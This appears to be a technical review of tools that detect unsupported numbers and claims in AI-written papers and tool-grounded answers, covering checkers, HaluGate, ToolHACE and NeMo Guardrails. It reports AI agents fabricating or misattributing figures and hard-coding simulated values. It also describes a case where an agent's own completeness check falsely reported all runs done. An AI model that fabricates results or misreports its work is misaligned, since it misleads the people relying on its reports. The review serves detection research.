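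Loosening the limits to no minimum word score and a *p* of up to 0.2 raises recall in the confirmation sample from 34% to 55% and lowers precision from 95% to 89%. This version also certifies almost 9% of the altered values, about seven times as many as before.

### Differences between agents

The researchers then ran the checker on all 135 submissions. It finished on 102, and 99 of those contained numbers it could check, 14,577 in total. Most of the submissions it didn't finish had result files too large to process, so the results may not hold for the biggest projects.

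| Agent | Papers checked | Average share of numbers certified | Average share with no match in the files | Passed the integrity gate, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 76% | 0.8% | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 63% | 0.8% | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 17% | 6.1% | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 17% | 5.1% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 14% | 1.0% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14 | 12% | 4.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 9% | 6.6% | 0 |
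| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 8% | 4.3% | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 | 8% | 3.2% | 0 |

The two OpenAI agents are far ahead. *Beyond fabrication* attributes this to their numbers being more traceable rather than their files being easier to read. It argues that the checker's recall doesn't differ between agents, because in the labelled sample the checker certified 50% of Sol's traceable numbers and 49% of the other agents'.

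That argument fails because the researchers chose the sample so that about 40% of its numbers were certified, which brings the two percentages closer together whatever the real recall is. And a checker that finds only a third of traceable numbers can't certify 76% of Astra's, even if all of them are traceable. Its recall must be much higher for Astra and Sol than for the rest, perhaps because they label their results more clearly or write simpler sentences. Their numbers may well be more traceable too, but the size of the gap is weak evidence of that.

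Claude Opus 5.5's results are hard to interpret for the same reason. On average it met slightly more of the judge's integrity criteria than Sol did, but the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. The judge applied only two or three criteria about traceable numbers to each submission, so it probably checked just a few headline results. The researchers read 14 of the uncertified numbers. Some were traceable but appeared in crowded sentences, while others had been calculated by the agent during writing and never saved. Without a larger labelled sample from this agent, it is impossible to tell whether the main problem is its reporting or the checker.

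All of this comes from one benchmark in the computational sciences, and papers in other fields may contain a different mix of errors. The agents are also no longer the newest.

### Running the code and tightening the rules

The checker can't tell whether the values in the result files are real. Unlike a tool log, which the application writes, these files are written by the agent's own code. If that code writes made-up values with clear labels, the checker will accept them.

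In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues address this by having a coding agent read a paper's code and run it where necessary. The agent judged 21.2% of 6,978 claims in 144 AI-written papers to be fabricated. Human experts checked 144 of the claims judged fabricated and confirmed 142, but they didn't look for fabrications the agent had missed.

The 21.2% is consistent with the finding that most unsupported numbers are misattributed, because Chen and colleagues use "fabrication" for any mismatch between the paper and the code or results. In most of their cases, the code doesn't carry out the experiment as described, often because hard-coded or simulated values replace a step. The reported result itself was the problem in only 3.0% of claims. Of those, 86% conflicted with the agent's stored logs or files, and some could be misattributed numbers.

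*VeriLoop* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) keeps to fixed rules but makes them stricter. If a table row cites a log file, the row's numbers must appear in that file. A mean and its standard deviation must appear on the same line of a log, which prevents an agent from combining the mean of one run with the spread of another. A number also fails if its sign is wrong. The rules still can't distinguish two results in the same file, so a baseline's score reported as the new method's could pass.

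In a test on 16 small research projects, the rules, together with a scan of the code, blocked five of the seven projects with defects. One of those five blocks was partly luck. The report gave a monthly sales total as 720.591 instead of 720.587, but the rules still blocked it after the researchers corrected the total, because it had converted other figures to different units. The same checks also blocked two of the nine sound projects. One report had correctly described a change of −1.4598 points as "1.4598 percentage points below", but the program treated the missing minus sign as an error.

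On 18 new projects without defects, the rules wrongly flagged 0.69% of numbers. At that rate, a paper with 147 numbers, the average in *Beyond fabrication*, would get about one false flag. Because there were no defects to find, the test doesn't measure how many real errors the rules would catch in new work.

### Recording the source while writing

All these checks reconstruct a link that the agent could have saved when it wrote the number. *Beyond fabrication* recommends giving results descriptive labels and inserting them into the paper directly from the files, which the researchers expect would remove most misattributions. This would plausibly prevent copying errors and misremembered numbers, but an agent could still insert the wrong result, just as a Proof-Carrying Numbers tag can point to the wrong year.

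Agents can keep such records on a large scale. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), 936 agents recorded the output files that 1.92 million of their published figures came from. A link to a file narrows the search greatly, but one file may hold the mean, the standard deviation and the baseline. A link to the exact entry would let a checker compare one label with one sentence, without searching or decoys.

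The record also has to cover what the agent failed to do. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of methods at two sizes but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check for missing runs, but the program took its list of runs from the schedule instead of the plan. It therefore reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started.

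## HaluGate, a trained detector that reads tool results

A program that only looks up numbers can't detect when an answer gives a false reason for them. HaluGate checks the words as well. It was published in December 2025 by vLLM, a project that develops open-source software for running language models. HaluGate is part of vLLM's Semantic Router, which sits between an application and its models and chooses a model for each request. As vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* explains, HaluGate checks an answer against the tool result, just as earlier detectors check one against a retrieved document.

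### Three small models

HaluGate runs three classifiers. Each is a version of ModernBERT, a model with about 150 million parameters that labels text instead of writing it.

1. The Sentinel reads the user's prompt and decides whether the answer needs a factual check. "When was Einstein born?" does, but a request for a poem about autumn doesn't.
2. The Detector reads the tool results, the question and the answer together. It gives each token of the answer a probability of being unsupported, marks those above a threshold (0.8 by default) and joins neighbouring ones into spans.
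3. The Explainer performs natural language inference, which means deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. If the tool results contradict a marked span, the span gets a severity of 4. If they neither support nor contradict it, it gets 2. If they support it, HaluGate treats the flag as a false alarm and drops it.

In the project's example, a user asks about the age of the Eiffel Tower. The tool returns the construction dates 1887–1889 and a height of 330 metres, but the model answers with 1950 and 500 metres. The Detector marks "1950" and "500 meters", and the Explainer labels both as contradictions.

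This is an easy case, because neither number appears in the tool result and a plain lookup would catch both. The example also simplifies the input by giving the two models a complete English sentence instead of the named fields that the tool returns. The Explainer receives the phrase "built in 1950", although the marked span is only "1950". A year alone isn't a claim that a source could contradict, so the software has to add some of the surrounding words, and the post doesn't explain how it chooses them.

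If a question needs checking but no tool has returned anything, HaluGate has no source text. It then labels the answer as unverified.

### The project's figures

All the performance figures for HaluGate come from the project itself, which reports 96.4% accuracy for the Sentinel on validation prompts. The Sentinel was trained on 50,000 prompts, half of them factual questions from collections such as TriviaQA and half creative, coding, opinion or maths tasks. According to llm-semantic-router's *HaluGate Sentinel*, the model was also right on all 27 prompts in a set of borderline cases, but is unreliable in languages other than English.

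Requests often mix the two types. "Write an email to investors about last year's revenue" is a writing task, but every number in the email needs checking. If the Sentinel skips this request, the other two models never run. An operator whose application gets its facts from tools could leave out the Sentinel and check every answer that follows a tool result.

vLLM reports that the Detector alone has an F1 of 59%, misses nearly half of hallucinations and is wrong in a third of its flags. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) reports matching figures for the larger of its two detectors, with a precision of 65% and a recall of 54%, measured by characters. HaluGate follows the same design but uses the smaller version of ModernBERT, which reached an F1 of only 55% in that paper, so the 59% may not be HaluGate's own result.

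Kovács and Recski trained and tested LettuceDetect on RAGTruth, a set of 18,000 answers in which people marked the unsupported parts. Models including GPT-4, Mistral and Llama 2 wrote the answers from web passages, news articles and business data. HaluGate's training data also include RAGTruth, which contains no tool calls.

The post argues that the Explainer makes up for the Detector's weaknesses, but gives no accuracy for the three stages together. The Explainer can only remove flags. Even if it removed every false flag and kept every correct one, F1 would rise only from 59% to 70%, because the Detector misses 46% of the hallucinated text. The project also tried a single model that marks and classifies at once, but its F1 was only 21.7%.

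HaluGate's main advantage is speed:

| Step | Median delay | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | 12 ms | 28 ms |
| Extracting the tool results | 1 ms | 3 ms |
| Detector | 45 ms | 89 ms |
| Explainer, per span | 18 ms | 42 ms |
| Sum | 76 ms | 162 ms |

The sums are too low for many answers because they include only one marked span and the Detector takes longer on longer contexts. According to the same post, it takes about 125 ms for 4,000 tokens of context and 365 ms for 16,000. These delays are still far below the 2 to 5 seconds that vLLM quotes for GPT-4 as a judge.

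The post estimates that the Sentinel skips about 35% of requests, while Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Semantic Router*, the project's white paper, put the share at 40–60%. They give the expected cost of a request as

cost = *S* + *p*(*D* + *kE*),

where *S*, *D* and *E* are the costs of the Sentinel, Detector and Explainer, *p* is the share of requests that need checking and *k* is the average number of marked spans. With the median delays, one span and 35% skipped, the cost is 12 + 0.65 × 63 = 53 ms, compared with 63 ms without a Sentinel. That saves 16%, and even a Sentinel that took no time would save only 35%. The post claims an "efficiency gain" of 72.2%, which would require the skipped requests to have much longer contexts than the rest.

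Long tool results cause a different problem, because ModernBERT can read only about 8,000 tokens at once. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) extended a detector of this type to 32,000 tokens and tested it on 337 answers about long documents. Its recall was 55%, compared with 6% for an 8,000-token model that lost part of the input in 95% of cases. The paper attributes the difference to the missing evidence, but that can't be the whole explanation, because missing evidence should make a detector flag more text, not less.

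### Tests with altered values

*ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing HaluGate's task. It starts from recorded conversations in which a model answered correctly from a tool result, and usually creates a mismatch by changing the tool result and leaving the answer alone. In one example, the changed tool result lists 17 "buy" and 3 "hold" recommendations for Apple's shares, but the answer still gives 30 and 10. The answer's wording doesn't reveal the error, so a detector has to compare the values.

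In part of the data, a language model changed one to three values, which could be numbers, names, dates or statuses. In another part, a program swapped in values from other calls to similar tools. The test set has 1,196 such mismatches, and reviewers agreed with 96% of the mismatch labels they checked. These are the F1 scores for marking the right span:

| Detector | Altered values | Added content |
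|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect, large | 11% | 55% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 51% | 69% |
| Kimi 2.6 as judge | 56% | 74% |
| ModernBERT-large, trained on ToolHACE | 59% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on ToolHACE | 72% | 83% |

LettuceDetect's 11% is a bad sign for HaluGate, which shares its design and some of its training data, but the scoring is strict. A marked span counts only if the text it shares with the correct span is at least 75% of the text the two cover together. If the wrong value is "1950" and the detector marks "in 1950", the overlap is 57% and the detector gets no credit. The judges' prompt included an instruction to mark only the wrong value, and the models trained on ToolHACE could learn this from examples. LettuceDetect had neither the instruction nor the examples. When detectors are scored only on whether they recognize that an answer contains an error, the gap on mismatches is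 much smaller, with 42% for LettuceDetect and 55% for GPT-4o.

In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) instead changed the answers, using a language model to rewrite one or two short pieces of each correct answer. Their tool results come from software development, such as test failures and search output. On 617 examples, with partial credit for partly correct spans, a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters reached an F1 of 72%, compared with 59% for a ModernBERT-style classifier and 33% for the general model gpt-oss-120b acting as a judge. The hardest cases were fluent answers with a single wrong version number, count, filename or status. The researchers reviewed only their code examples by hand, so some labels in the tool-result examples may be wrong.

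Training on the right data clearly helps. KR Labs, the group behind LettuceDetect, reports that Semantic Router now supports these newer models, so a current installation may do better than the 2025 version.

Neither test reports results for numbers separately from names and statuses, so neither shows how often a detector flags a changed digit, unit or date. A developer can measure this for digits by copying correct answers, changing one digit in each copy, and counting how often the detector flags the copy but not the original. Without the originals, a detector that flags every number would get a perfect score.

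### What each kind of check can catch

The following statements are about the invented company, whose revenue rose to 4,812,300,000 in 2025. The last two columns are predictions based on how the methods work, not test results.

| Statement | Number lookup | Trained text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue rose because of demand in Asia | Nothing to check | Can mark the reason |
| The chief executive, Anna Berg, expects more growth | Nothing to check | Can mark the name |
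| Revenue fell to $4.81 billion | Passes | Can mark "fell" |
| The margin was 18.1% in 2024 | Passes | Can mark "2024" |
| Revenue was $4.18 billion | Flags | May miss it |
| Revenue was $4.81 billion | Passes | May flag it |

A lookup also misses quantities that the answer only implies, as in "profits held up well". *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) classifies these as a separate level of hallucination. It searches for them with a list of patterns and word matching, so it treats its counts as lower bounds.

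A lookup always distinguishes 4.81 from 4.18, while a trained classifier's ability to do so depends on its training data. A lookup can also search a table of any length, and fixed rules handle rounding and units, which a classifier has to learn from examples. The correct growth rate of 9.3% is even harder for the Explainer, which would have to divide one revenue by the other to determine that the tool results support it.

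### NeMo Guardrails and the judge that runs out of tokens

A large language model can do that division and also read the words. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's library for screening the inputs and outputs of AI applications, includes a fact check that uses such a model. NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* gives an example prompt that contains the evidence and the answer and asks the model whether the evidence supports the answer, yes or no. The library turns the reply into a score and blocks the answer if the score is below 0.5. The evidence normally comes from a knowledge base, but a developer can supply tool results instead.

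The verdict covers the whole answer, so a correct "no" for the company answer would also block the three accurate figures, and it wouldn't identify the margin or the research budget as the problem. A developer could ask the judge to list the unsupported passages, as Ivanov and colleagues did.

NVIDIA gives no accuracy figure for the check and warns that it depends strongly on how well the judge follows the prompt. In the ToolHACE test above, judges came close to the ModernBERT models trained for the task, but in the test on developer tools, gpt-oss-120b fell far behind. None of these judges is among the strongest current models, which would probably do better. But even a strong judge can accept misattributed numbers, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in the AI-written papers.

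A reasoning model used as a judge can also run out of tokens before it writes "yes" or "no", because its chain of thought counts towards its token limit. NeMo Guardrails then scores the answer 0.0 and blocks it. The default limit is 1,024 tokens, and NVIDIA tells developers to set one that leaves room for both the reasoning and the verdict.

Blocking is the safer default, since otherwise an answer could get through just because it was hard to check. But the user gets the same refusal whether the judge found an error or ran out of tokens. If 2% of checks ran out of tokens, that alone would block 2% of answers, probably including many long ones with a lot of evidence to compare. The operator should log these cases separately, because they need a higher token limit or a second attempt, and counting them as hallucinations would make the model look worse than it is.

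### Choosing a response to a flag

When HaluGate detects a hallucination, it can block the answer, add a warning to the text, put the details in the HTTP headers (data sent with the answer but not shown to users), or only write to a log. vLLM Semantic Router's *Hallucination Detection* recommends headers for development, visible warnings for users and blocking for high-stakes applications. Its example for tool-based answers uses blocking.

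Blocking makes sense only if enough of the flags are right. The larger LettuceDetect had 80% precision and 78% recall on whole answers from RAGTruth. *Fast and Faithful* reports that 43% of RAGTruth answers contain a hallucination. If the same is true of the test set, LettuceDetect falsely flags about 14% of clean answers. In an application where 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it would then block 39 wrong answers and 136 correct ones. HaluGate's higher threshold and its Explainer should reduce the false alarms, but an operator should measure by how much before turning on blocking.

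With the Explainer's labels, a system can compromise by blocking contradictions and merely annotating unsupported claims. An annotation works best when it points to the doubtful words. NeMo Guardrails has a warning mode for a separate check, based on resampled answers, which tells the user that the previous answer "is prone to hallucination and may not be accurate". If the answer contains five figures, the warning doesn't show the user which one to check.

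HaluGate has no setting for regeneration, but an application can return the marked span and the tool result to the model and ask for a new draft. Each new draft needs its own check, and retries can't remove errors that the detector misses. If 10% of drafts are wrong, independently of each other, and the detector has the error rates above, then 2.8% of the drafts that pass are wrong, regardless of the number of retries. For a miscopied figure, a program can insert the value from the log instead, provided it can identify which entry the sentence is about.

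Sending flagged answers to a human reviewer takes the most work. At the rates above, the reviewer would see 175 of every 1,000 answers, and 136 of those would be fine. That workload is realistic for medical reports but not for a busy chat service. *TruthLens*, an earlier proposal from the vLLM Semantic Router project, varies the response by use. It escalates uncertain answers in customer support and intervenes little in marketing.

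Blocking, regeneration and review before release also require the system to hold back the answer until the check ends. Many chat services show the text as the model writes it, so the user has already read most of the answer by the time the Detector receives all of it.
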